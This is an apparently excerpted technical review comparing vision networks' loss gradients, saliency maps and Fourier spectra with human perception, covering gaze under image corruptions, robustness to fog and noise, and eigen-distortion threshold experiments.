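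This is the best numerical support for the 2018 claim, because an adversarially trained network ranked first and the comparison used maps from people rather than the researchers' own impressions. It supports the claim only as to where the gradient is large. Fel's thesis also links robustness to agreement with human maps in networks whose output can change no more than their input does.

The training goal also matters. Among the 2026 networks that Chang Ortega and colleagues trained both to classify images and to model them, agreement with ClickMe was best when modelling had a weight of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (pure classification) to 1. At 0 the maps were diffuse and fragmented, and well above 0.3 they lost their focus on the object. On a test of how similar people find distorted image patches, the best weight was 0.6, so the network whose maps best matched ClickMe was not the one that best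 matched people's judgments of distortions.

### Where adversarial changes fall

An adversarial attack shows how following a network's gradient changes a picture, which an importance map doesn't show because it marks regions. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class. They followed the gradient for three steps and searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They correlated the size of the change at each pixel with the ClickMe map. If a network relied on a dog's face, a successful attack should mostly alter the face.

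Attacks on more accurate networks generally fell less on the features people use, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. MixNet-L, which was 79% accurate, had an alignment of 0.38. EVA, a giant transformer with almost 90% accuracy, had an alignment of −0.15, meaning that the attacks tended to avoid those features. These alignment scores are raw correlations, so MixNet-L's 0.38 is a better result than DenseNet121's 38%.

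Harmonised networks had the best alignment. A successful attack on one of them might distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Adversarially trained networks had only moderate alignment, which is hard to reconcile with their top position in the 2025 study. The two studies tested different individual networks, and one smoothed the gradients while the other used a short attack. A map can also agree fairly well with people overall even when much of its strength is in the background.

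As in the haze and ripple example, a high score doesn't show which corruption would harm the network, because both measures ignore the sign of the gradient.

### How corruption shifts human gaze

Fog may change which parts of a picture people use by hiding some of them, so the ClickMe map for a clear photograph may not be the right comparison for a network's map of the foggy version. Che, Borji and colleagues (2019), in *How is Gaze Influenced by Image Transformations?*, recorded eye movements as people looked at 100 original pictures and 18 altered versions of each, for four seconds per picture and with no task.

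The researchers also calculated how well people's gaze agrees from one viewer to another. The score below discounts the general tendency to look at the centre, and 0.5 is chance:

| Corruption | Milder and stronger setting | Agreement between viewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.733 |
| Contrast loss | 40% and 20% of the original range | 0.722 and 0.702 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.32 and 0.45 | 0.706 and 0.696 |
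| JPEG | Quality 5 and 0 | 0.703 and 0.705 |
| Motion blur | 15 and 35 pixels | 0.664 and 0.651 |

Noise, JPEG compression and the milder contrast loss shifted gaze little, even though the stronger noise setting exceeds the most severe level in ImageNet-C. Cropping, rotation and strong motion blur shifted gaze much more. Noise and blur both damage fine detail, so the spatial frequencies a corruption affects aren't enough to predict how much it shifts gaze.

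On one noisy picture, a network built to predict human gaze highlighted a hand instead of the face that people looked at. So a corruption that hardly changes where people look can still make a model's gaze predictions wrong.

The study didn't include fog. It also measured where people look when they have no task, which may differ from the parts of an image they need to name an object. Someone can look at a dog's face but recognise the dog by its outline. The results can't replace new human maps for corrupted images, but they are a reason to collect them.

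### A fair protocol

To compare a network with people on foggy or noisy photographs, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Give people and the network the same corrupted pictures, and match the strengths of the corruptions by a stated rule.
2. Collect human maps with a two-person game like Clicktionary. A network partner might fail in fog for reasons of its own and so influence what players select. Each person should see only one version of a photograph.
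3. Compute the loss gradient for the correct label at the same corrupted picture, take its size at each pixel, and blur the human and network maps equally.
4. Measure the agreement between two groups of people separately for each corruption, and divide the network's score by it.
5. Compare the network's map for the foggy picture with the human map for the clear one as well.

The last step tests whether the network's map only locates the dog or also reflects how fog changes which parts of the image people use. If the network's map for the foggy image matches both human maps equally well, it may only be locating the dog.

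The score also needs a correction for the centre. Let $\rho_{HM}$ be the rank correlation between the human map and the model's, and $\rho_{HC}$ and $\rho_{MC}$ their correlations with an average human map made from other pictures with the same corruption. The agreement that remains is the partial correlation

$$\rho_{HM\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{HM}-\rho_{HC}\,\rho_{MC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{HC}^2)(1-\rho_{MC}^2)}}$$

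Suppose the human and model maps correlate at 0.30, while the average map correlates at 0.40 with the human map and 0.50 with the model map. The partial correlation is 0.13, so more than half of the apparent agreement came from both maps favouring the centre. The experimenter can repeat the calculation with an edge map in place of the average map. The edge map needs to come from the corrupted picture rather than the clean photograph, because noise creates edges everywhere and fog removes them.

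Raters can still judge the maps by eye if they don't know where the maps come from. After naming the object in a corrupted picture, a rater could see two maps in random order and choose the one that better shows what helped them recognize it. Some of the maps should come from an edge detector and some from a network with random weights, and all the maps should have the same blur and brightness scale. If raters choose the edge detector's maps as often as the trained network's, their choices don't show that the network uses what they use.

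## Comparing the gradient's spatial frequencies with human sensitivity

Whether haze or fine grain would do more harm in part of an image depends on how finely the gradient, including its sign, varies there. A map of where the gradient is large omits the sign, so it doesn't show which would do more harm. The Fourier transform measures this variation by spatial frequency. Experiments on human vision also measure sensitivity by spatial frequency, so the two can be compared.

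### The gradient with respect to waves

A photograph is a sum of waves, so we can measure how the loss changes when one wave gets stronger, just as we can when one pixel gets brighter. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the Fourier transform of the ordinary loss gradient gives this change, so no further pass through the network is needed.

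The proof uses the unitary version of the transform, which divides the earlier formula by $N$. With this scaling, the transform $\mathcal{F}$ acts like a rotation of the axes and preserves lengths and angles. Let $\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}x$ be the photograph's Fourier coefficients, so that $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\hat{x}$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\hat{x}$ is the pixel gradient multiplied by the adjoint (the conjugate transpose, marked with a star) of $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$:

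$$\nabla_{\hat{x}}L = (\mathcal{F}^{-1})^{*}\,\nabla_x L = \mathcal{F}\,\nabla_x L$$

The last step holds because the adjoint of a unitary matrix is its inverse. The approximation for small changes then has the same form in waves as in pixels. With $\hat{g}_k$ and $\hat{\delta}_k$ for the coefficients of the gradient and of the change, and a bar for the complex conjugate,

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \sum_k \overline{\hat{g}_k}\;\hat{\delta}_k$$

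To a first approximation, then, adding a wave to the photograph changes the loss only if the gradient contains the same wave.

A row of four pixels with gradient $(3,-1,-1,-1)$ shows how this works:

| Wave | Part of the gradient | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Zero frequency (all pixels equal) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Low frequency (one cycle per row) | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 8 |
| Highest frequency (two cycles per row) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 |

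The parts add up to the gradient, and their powers add up to 12, the sum of the gradient's squared entries. A corruption has unit size if its squared pixel changes sum to one. A unit-size corruption shaped like the low-frequency part, (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0), raises the loss by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. One shaped like the high-frequency part, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), raises it by $\sqrt{4}$, or 2.00.

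These figures assume the stripes are positioned where they raise the loss most. Shifting the low-frequency corruption by one pixel, to (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71), reduces its effect to zero. Shifting the high-frequency one by a pixel makes the loss fall by 2.00. A wave's power sets its largest possible effect, but its actual effect also depends on its phase.

### What the spectrum predicts for random noise

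Camera noise puts its stripes in random places. Suppose that noise with an average of zero spreads a total energy $E$ evenly over the $n_b$ Fourier coefficients in band $b$, and that the gradient has power $P_b$ in that band. The first-order change in the loss then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{E\,P_b}{n_b}}$$

The gradient therefore predicts how much the loss varies from one noise sample to the next, but not whether noise raises the loss on average.

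In the four-pixel row, the low frequency has twice the power of the highest, but that power is split across two coefficients instead of one. Random noise with $E = 1$ therefore gives a standard deviation of 2.00 in both bands. An attacker who can choose the phase, however, does more damage at the low frequency.

The average change depends on curvature. If adding a wave raises the loss by 0.5 and subtracting it lowers the loss by 0.3, the gradient accounts for a change of 0.4 in either direction, and curvature accounts for an average rise of 0.1. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the average is

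$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\,\delta_j]$$

If there are only two classes and their scores vary linearly with the pixels, the gradient also determines the curvature: $H = \frac{p}{1-p}\,g\,g^{\top}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Noise then raises the loss most on average in the same bands where it makes the loss vary most. ReLU networks are linear within a small region around each picture, so this may hold for very faint noise, but visible noise can easily push a picture out of its region.

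### The spectra of trained networks

To summarize the transform, Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the gradient's three colour channels, squared the amplitude of each coefficient and added up the results in rings one cycle per image wide. The gradient spectrum is each ring's share of the total:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|\hat{g}(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|\hat{g}(u,v)|^2}$$

Here $r(u,v)$ is the wave's frequency, rounded to a whole number. They computed the shares for each of 1,000 validation images before averaging them, so the images on which a model is least confident don't dominate the average.

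The definition omits zero frequency, so it doesn't cover a uniform brightening of the picture. Averaging the colours also removes changes that brighten red while darkening green. Because outer rings contain more waves, a gradient with equal power in every wave has a spectrum that rises with frequency.

The spectra varied with the dataset and the training:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | ImageNet |
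|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly high | Mostly low | Broad, with a peak in the middle |
| Gaussian noise added | Slightly lower than standard | Slightly lower than standard | Slightly lower than standard |
| Adversarial | Mostly low | Mostly low | Mostly low |

"High" and "low" frequencies are relative to image size. The researchers later divided the frequency range into thirds, with boundaries at about 5 and 11 cycles per image for CIFAR-10 and at 37 and 75 for ImageNet. The high frequencies of a CIFAR-10 image would therefore count as low in an ImageNet image.

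Other changes to the training pictures also shifted the gradient's spectrum. Networks trained on heavily blurred, noisy, pixelated or JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 pictures had more of their gradient power at low frequencies. So did a network trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the textures of other images, which was meant to make networks rely on shape. In each case the training pictures had lost reliable fine detail.

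Two checks suggest that the gradient's spectrum reflects how a network behaves. When the researchers added single waves to test pictures, as in a Fourier heat map, the standard CIFAR-10 network made most errors at medium and high frequencies and the house-number network at low and medium ones, in line with their spectra. Attacks that follow the gradient also had nearly the same spectra as the gradients, as one would expect. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that attacks on networks trained on low-pass-filtered pictures were concentrated in the frequencies that the filter had let through.

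*The Scissors Effect* (2026) confirms the difference between standard and adversarially trained models. It takes the logarithm of the amplitudes, averages around each ring and reports the share that falls in the upper half of the frequency range. This share averaged 0.48 for standard models and 0.28 for adversarially trained ones. A flat gradient, with equal power in every wave, would score 0.5, so the standard models' gradients were close to flat. The 2023 definition, which adds up power around each ring, would put about three quarters of a flat gradient's power in the upper half. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the researchers treated the rings the same way.

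The evidence on transformers has changed since 2023. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer was sensitive to both middle and high frequencies. In *The Scissors Effect*, a vision transformer scored 0.37 and ResNet-50 scored 0.55. The average frequencies that Mehrpanah and colleagues measured in 2025 are consistent with this difference. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (Garity, Fel and colleagues, 2024) compared the saliency maps of more than 150 models. The more accurate models had less high-frequency energy in their maps, and transformers had less than convolutional networks of equal accuracy.

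That survey used saliency maps, whose spectrum can be very different from the gradient's if they drop the sign, as in the haze and ripple example. Despite the trend, the models also didn't behave like people. When Garity and colleagues gave them pictures that combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, even the best model reached only about half of human performance. Better classifiers tend to have smoother maps, but in the ClickMe comparisons they agreed less with people about which regions matter.

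### Whether the spectrum foretold failures in fog

If low-frequency gradients make a network fragile to low-frequency corruption, an adversarially trained network should do badly in fog and well under JPEG compression. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested this on photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, using the second of five levels of corruption. They also trained networks with a penalty that shapes the spectrum directly. For a low-frequency spectrum, the training loss is

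$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

which penalizes the share of gradient power above 37 cycles per image. Another version of the penalty spreads the power evenly over the rings. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

| Network | Clean | Fog | Contrast loss | Defocus blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 44.6 | 40.9 | 59.2 | 74.1 |
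| Adversarially trained | 81.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 58.4 | 79.0 |
| Low-frequency penalty ($\lambda=1$) | 83.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Even-spread penalty ($\lambda=0.5$) | 88.5 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 65.8 | 78.1 |
| Gaussian noise added | 84.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 38.8 | 71.4 |

The adversarially trained network fits the prediction: it scored 31 points below the standard network in fog and 5 points above it under JPEG. But the network with the low-frequency penalty also has a low-frequency gradient, and it scored two points above the standard network in fog. If the test set has ImageNet's usual 50 photographs per class, that two-point lead could be chance, but the 33-point gap between this network and the adversarially trained one is too large to be. A low-frequency gradient alone therefore doesn't explain the adversarially trained network's failure in fog.

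Blur leads to the same conclusion. It removes fine detail, so a network with a low-frequency gradient should handle it well. The low-frequency penalty raised accuracy under defocus blur by 12 points, but the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one under all four kinds of blur tested. It also had no advantage on photographs with everything above 20 cycles per image removed, scoring 54.3% against the standard network's 54.2%. On heavily low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 pictures, however, adversarial training raised accuracy from 19% to 68%.

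Networks trained towards the same spectrum can behave differently. With the even-spread penalty, doubling $\lambda$ to 1 lowered accuracy in fog from 59.7% to 40.5%, although clean accuracy fell by only three points. Training with Gaussian noise shifted the spectrum only slightly but lowered accuracy under defocus blur by 20 points.

What fog does to a photograph may explain why the spectrum is a poor guide to it. Fog and contrast loss both weaken the photograph's own waves. If the contrast falls by a small fraction $a$, the first-order change in the loss is

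$$-a\sum_i g_i\,(x_i-\bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness. The sum depends on whether the gradient's waves line up with the photograph's, and the spectrum discards this information along with the phases. Besides, the second level of contrast loss removes more than half of the contrast, which is not a small change. Brightening, which leaves the contrast mostly intact, barely affected the adversarially trained network: accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.0%, a smaller drop than the standard network's. The network's weakness seems to be for faint pictures more than for low-frequency damage in general.

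A low-frequency gradient spectrum also doesn't make a network robust to adversarial attacks. Huang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on low-pass filtered images, which shifted its sensitivity toward low frequencies, as adversarial training does. Its accuracy under attack was 0.05%, compared with 51.69% for an adversarially trained network.

### Where the high-frequency power comes from

Researchers disagree about what the fine detail in standard networks' gradients means. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) treat much of it as an artefact of how convolutional networks shrink an image from layer to layer. They studied the gradients of class scores, but the loss gradient is a weighted sum of these, so the same mechanism applies to it.

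The main cause they identify is max-pooling, which replaces a small block of values with the largest. When software computes the gradient, it assigns the whole derivative to that value and zero to the others. In a row of four values where the first is largest, a derivative of 1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), a spike with equal power at every frequency. Average-pooling would give (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has power only at zero frequency. Repeated across the image, the spikes form a checkerboard. Striding, in which a filter skips positions as it slides over the image, adds to the pattern.

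Muzellec and colleagues tracked the gradient's spectrum backwards through ResNet-50 and found that high-frequency power rose sharply wherever the network shrinks the image. An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile, so the high-frequency power doesn't require learning. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced this power, and so did sliding the pooling window one position at a time in another network, VGG16.

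They then tested whether the high frequencies help predict the network's output. They changed pictures slightly, predicted the new output from the gradient, and repeated the prediction after removing more and more of the gradient's high frequencies. The error hardly grew, even when only the coarsest part remained. The error was much larger when they set the gradient to zero or shuffled its pixels. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and proposed FORGrad, which filters them out before drawing a saliency map. FORGrad uses the cut-off that scores best on a test in which software removes or restores pixels in order of importance.

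Filtering raised the plain gradient's score on that test from 0.18 to 0.28 for ResNet-50. On another test, which blanks out random sets of pixels, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.39. The researchers attribute this to the test's bias toward grainy maps, since random grainy maps scored 0.31 and random smooth ones 0.14. Neither test measures the effect of fine noise, because both replace pixels outright. Filtering helped less with a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling.

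Mehrpanah and colleagues argue instead that filtering out the grain makes the map less faithful. Their theorem links the grain to how abruptly the network's output changes as pixels get brighter or darker. Each has a spectrum, and for photographs the theorem relates how quickly the two spectra fall off at high frequencies.

The argument starts by approximating a trained network as a sum of bumps, one for each training image $x_i$:

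$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x-x_i)$$

For ReLU networks, the bump $k$ resembles $e^{-|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference from the training image. This function has a sharp peak at $\Delta = 0$, where its slope flips from positive to negative. At some position along a row of pixels, the photograph goes from darker to lighter than the training image. The slope flips there, so the gradient jumps from positive to negative between neighbouring pixels, and a jump contains high frequencies.

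Near the crossing at position $\tau^*$, the difference is roughly proportional to the distance from it, $\Delta \approx \alpha(\tau-\tau^*)$. Anything that changes sharply with brightness therefore changes equally sharply with position, apart from a scale factor. If the bump had a rounded peak, the gradient would change sign gradually and have much less power at high frequencies.

The theorem covers only the highest frequencies and needs strong assumptions, including that the bump picture holds for real networks. Experiments support it for plain convolutional networks, whose gradients became smoother on four datasets when the researchers rounded off the ReLU. The prediction failed in a vision transformer, where replacing ReLU with the smoother GELU raised the average frequency from 0.239 to 0.248 instead of lowering it.

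The theorem concerns how abruptly a network's output responds. An untrained network can respond abruptly without having learned anything about dogs, so the theorem doesn't prove that a network identifies dogs by their whiskers. Some evidence suggests that the abruptness is useful. When training was not capped, networks with a more rounded ReLU ended up less accurate on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. But standard ways of setting a network's initial weights suit the ordinary ReLU, which could also explain part of the difference.

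### Both accounts can hold

Whether the high frequencies matter depends on the corruption. In the four-pixel example, filtering out the highest frequency leaves the gradient (2, 0, −2, 0). The predicted changes in the loss for two faint corruptions, each of size 0.1, are:

| Corruption | Full gradient | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse (0.07, 0, −0.07, 0) | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Ripple (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | +0.20 | 0 |

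Conclusions about the gradient's high frequencies depend on which corruptions are tested. A researcher who tested only coarse corruptions would conclude that these frequencies are noise, however much power the gradient has there, while one who tested ripples would conclude that filtering ruins the prediction.

By the same reasoning, if the image changes in the 2024 test had been white noise, removing most of the gradient's power would have removed most of its ability to predict them, and the error would have approached that of the zero gradient. The error instead stayed close to that of the full gradient, which suggests either that the changes were mostly coarse or that the gradients had less high-frequency power than their grainy look implies. A filtered gradient may therefore predict about as well as a full one for fog, but this is much less likely for camera noise.

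Attacks show that high frequencies can lower a network's accuracy. Huang and colleagues split successful attacks into coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) parts and added each part separately to clean pictures. Against standard CIFAR-10 networks, the fine part lowered accuracy more than a coarse part of the same bandwidth. The coarse part lowered it more on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels wide. None of the fine attacks would have worked if the fine part of the gradient were only an artefact with no effect on the output.

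How well the gradient predicts a model's response also depends on the strength of the corruption. Suppose the two largest values in a max-pooling block are 5.0 and 4.9. The gradient reflects only the larger value, so it implies that lowering that value by 0.3 would lower the output by 0.3. The output actually falls only to 4.9, because the second value becomes the maximum. Such switches become more common as noise gets stronger, making the checkerboard in the gradient a less accurate guide. The gradient's high-frequency power can therefore describe the response to a barely measurable ripple exactly but the response to visible grain poorly.

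An experiment could test this by adding coarse clouds, fine grain and small steps along the gradient to the same photographs, each at several strengths. It would then compare the measured change in the loss with the predictions of the full and the filtered gradient. If both accounts are right, filtering should not make the predictions worse for the clouds, but should make them much worse for faint grain and matter less as the grain gets stronger.

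### Setting the spectrum beside the human channel

The experiment that placed the human channel at about 28 to 56 cycles per image used noise with equal total energy in each octave. The comparable quantity for a network is the gradient's power per wave in each octave, $P_b/n_b$, which determines how much the loss varies when each octave receives noise of equal energy. Adding up the power around each ring is misleading because higher octaves contain more waves. In an image 224 pixels wide, about 75% of the waves up to 112 cycles per image lie in the top octave and 19% in the human channel. A gradient with equal power in every wave would therefore seem to favour the finest detail, although it is equally sensitive to noise in every octave.

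Read this way, the near-flat gradients of standard networks are consistent with the broad channels that Subramanian and colleagues measured in 2023 by adding noise. Both are broader than the human pattern. A human-like gradient would have high power per wave between 28 and 56 cycles and very little elsewhere.

Adversarial training doesn't produce that pattern. It moves the gradient's power towards the low end of the range, and in the noise experiment it widened a channel that was already too wide. Yet the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks look the most meaningful to people, and one of these networks agreed best with ClickMe in the 2025 comparison. So training can make the maps more like human ones while shifting the spectrum below the frequencies people rely on.

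ClickMe maps are averages over many players and vary smoothly across the picture, so a smooth gradient on a dog's face will match them well whatever frequencies people need to recognize the face. Photographs also have most of their power at low frequencies, so a low-frequency gradient may look natural without matching human sensitivity. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined the spectra of images sampled from the inputs that CIFAR-10 networks assign to a class. The images from standard networks had flat spectra, like white noise, and those from more robust networks had spectra closer to those of real photographs.

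It is less certain how far below the human channel the gradient moves. The 2023 study counts everything up to 37 cycles per image as "low", which includes the lower part of the human channel. The robust models' score of 0.28 in *The Scissors Effect* also means that their gradients still have a fair amount of fine detail, at least on a logarithmic scale, which gives weak waves more weight.

Shao and colleagues made the comparison octave by octave in 2026, using the spectra of attacks in place of the gradient itself. Some of their networks had learned to imitate brain scans of people looking at the same pictures, which made them more robust to attack. Across seven such networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of attack power in two of the bands and fell with it in two others:

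| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The row for frequencies below 3.5 covers nearly two octaves, and each of the others covers one. The near-perfect correlation in the human channel suggests that networks with a more human-like spectrum are more robust, but the shifts in the spectrum were small, and training networks directly to favour that band did not make them more robust. The attacks also measure the gradient only indirectly. They could change every pixel by at most a fixed amount, so they depend mostly on the signs of the gradient's entries rather than their sizes. Attacks with a limit on total energy, which stay closer to the gradient, gave similar profiles.

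The 2023 experiments by Krishnamachari and colleagues include a network trained with a penalty that confined most of its gradient's power to between 37 and 75 cycles per image, fairly close to the human band. In fog, the network scored 53.1% with a weak penalty and 39.6% with a strong one, compared with 44.6% for the standard network. Under blur, it differed little from the standard network at either setting.

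Many commercial models don't make their gradients available, but experimenters can still measure a model's frequency sensitivity from its answers. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest using contrast sensitivity to find the frequencies at which a multimodal model is weakest. For open models, the most direct comparison would be to compute the loss gradient on the same low-contrast greyscale photographs that people saw in the masking experiment, then check whether ranking the octaves by power per wave gives the same order as the network's own noise thresholds. If it doesn't, the gradient is a poor guide even to the network's response to visible noise, and a match between the gradient's spectrum and the human channel would mean little.

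## Predicting which distortions people will notice most

A loss gradient is a single direction of change, but people can notice many kinds of change, such as haze, grain, stripes or a blue tint, each with its own detection threshold. A colour picture 224 pixels square can change in 150,528 independent directions, one for each pixel value. To a first approximation, the gradient predicts no effect for changes along the 150,527 independent directions at right angles to it. In the haze and ripple example, the smooth gradient predicted that the ripple would have no effect.

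Unlike visibility, a gradient also has a sign and depends on the label used to compute the loss. Adding faint stripes to a photograph is about as visible as subtracting them, but the loss may rise in one case and fall in the other. Computing the loss for "cat" instead of "dog" changes the gradient but not how visible the stripes are.

### From one gradient to a matrix

The Fisher information matrix describes a model's sensitivity in many directions at once. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, computed it for a classifier from the loss gradients for all possible labels, not just the correct one. With $g_c$ for the gradient of the loss for label $c$ and $p_c$ for the probability the model gives that label,

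$$F = \sum_c p_c\, g_c\, g_c^{\top}$$

Each product $g_c g_c^{\top}$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of the gradient's $i$th and $j$th entries. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, $\delta^{\top} g_c g_c^{\top}\delta$ is the square of the predicted change in the loss for label $c$. So $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ averages this square over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. Half of this average approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new class probabilities are from the old ones.

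Averaging the gradients without squaring them would always give zero ($\sum_c p_c\,g_c = 0$), because the probabilities must add up to one after any change to the image.

With only two classes, the matrix adds little to the gradient. If $p$ is the probability of "dog" and $v = \nabla_x z_{\text{cat}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{dog}}$, the two gradients are $(1-p)v$ and $-pv$, and the formula reduces to

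$$F = p(1-p)\,v\,v^{\top}$$

This matrix responds only to changes along $v$. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) that its rank, the number of independent directions it responds to, can't exceed the number of classes. The limit is actually one lower because the weighted gradients cancel. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the matrix responds to at most 999 directions out of 150,528. It predicts that people can't see a change in any of the others, however strong, but grain that leaves every class probability unchanged can still be obvious.

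The factor $p(1-p)$ causes another problem. It falls from 0.24 to 0.01 as confidence rises from 60% to 99%. The loss gradient shrinks with confidence in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues want this effect because they use the matrix to measure how easily an attack can change the model's answer. It is a drawback for predicting visibility, because people don't get worse at seeing grain when they are surer that the animal is a dog.

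Both problems become smaller if the matrix describes a network's internal features instead of its final probabilities. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* treats the features $f(x)$ as responses in a visual system and assumes that each one carries random Gaussian noise of equal strength. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. Leaving out a constant that depends on the noise, the Fisher matrix is then

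$$F = J^{\top}J$$

and $\delta^{\top}F\delta = \|J\delta\|^2$ is the squared distance by which the change moves the features. An early layer can have more features than the image has pixels, so it need not be blind to any direction. No label enters the calculation.

### Eigen-distortions and predicted thresholds

An eigenvector of $F$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount of stretch. If $e$ is an eigenvector of length one, adding $\alpha e$ to the photograph moves the features by $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda}$. An observer can detect the change once this movement stands out from the noise, say when it reaches a distance $\beta$. Setting $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda} = \beta$ gives the predicted threshold:

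$$T(e) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

The model predicts that the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most noticeable change and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the least noticeable. These two changes are called eigen-distortions. Strictly, the formula gives a lower bound on the threshold of any observer who relies on these noisy responses. If people's thresholds are a constant multiple of this bound, the threshold for the least noticeable distortion divided by the threshold for the most noticeable one is $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}$, because the multiple and $\beta$ cancel.

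Take an image of two pixels and a model with

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5 & 7.5 \\ 7.5 & 8.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are a haze, which brightens both pixels, and a ripple, which brightens one and darkens the other. With $\beta = 0.04$ and an invented human observer, the comparison is:

| Distortion | Eigenvalue | Predicted threshold | Human threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze (0.71, 0.71) | 16 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
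| Ripple (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Ratio of ripple to haze | | 4 | 3 |

The model has the order right but overstates the difference.

For a colour picture 224 pixels square, the matrix would have about 23 billion entries, far too many to store. Power iteration avoids this because it only needs the product of the matrix and an image, which software can compute without building the matrix. It starts from random noise, multiplies by $F$, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication scales the image's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. In the two-pixel example, starting from (1, 0), one step gives a direction proportional to (8.5, 7.5) and the next gives (128.5, 127.5), which is almost pure haze.

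To find the least noticeable distortion, one first subtracts the largest eigenvalue from every diagonal entry of $F$. The eigenvalues 16 and 1 become 0 and −15, so repeated multiplication now leads to the ripple.

For a classifier's output, each multiplication needs the loss gradients for all the labels. Zhao and colleagues cut the calculation on ImageNet from about 48 seconds to 3 by sampling labels from the model's probabilities, drawing about a fifth as many labels as there are classes.

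### Testing the predictions on people

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) measured human thresholds for distortions from several models, using the same six photographs for each. On each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and had to choose the one that looked more distorted. The pictures spanned 18 degrees of visual angle. A staircase procedure adjusted each distortion's strength over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which the person chose correctly 75% of the time.

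For each model, the researchers took the human thresholds for detecting the distortions it predicted would be least and most noticeable. They scored the model by the logarithm of the ratio of the first threshold to the second, averaged over people and photographs. The reasoning is that higher scores are better because a model with human-like sensitivity will find the changes that are easiest and hardest for people to see, and no other pair can produce a larger human ratio. They did not score how close this ratio came to the one the model predicted.

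In the two-pixel example, the first model scores the logarithm of 3, or 1.1. A second model with eigenvalues of 100 for changes to the left pixel alone and 1 for changes to the right pixel alone would predict a ratio of 10. But each of these changes contains equal parts of haze and ripple, so the invented observer would see both equally well, and the second model would score zero. The method therefore detects when a model selects the wrong distortions, but not when it selects the right ones and predicts badly how much they differ.

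In the first experiment, 10 people viewed distortions from six layers of VGG16, a 2014 object classifier. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the late ones. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier to see when they came from deeper layers, but in general so were those predicted to be least noticeable. Late layers were thus nearly insensitive to some changes that people saw easily.

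The researchers suggest that the late layers may have become insensitive to too many image changes, which would make sense for a network that has to recognize a dog in any light. The architecture may also be responsible. The last layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some changes to the image can't affect it.

The second experiment, with 19 people, tested models that the researchers had fitted to human ratings of distorted images. One was an ordinary four-layer convolutional network. Another was VGG16 with adjustable weights on its layers. A third, called On-Off, imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. On-Off filters the image to bring out local differences in brightness, in one channel for light spots and another for dark ones. It then divides each response by the local brightness and by the local contrast. These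 divisions, known as gain control, make the model less sensitive to a given amount of grain on fur than on a plain wall. The researchers also tested versions of On-Off with parts removed:

| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation with ratings of new images |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 436,908 | 0.86 |
| VGG16, reweighted | 13 | 0.84 |
| On-Off | 12 | 0.82 |
| On-Off with one channel | Fewer than 12 | 0.83 |
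| The same, without contrast gain control | Fewer still | 0.74 |
| The same, without any gain control | Fewest | 0.66 |

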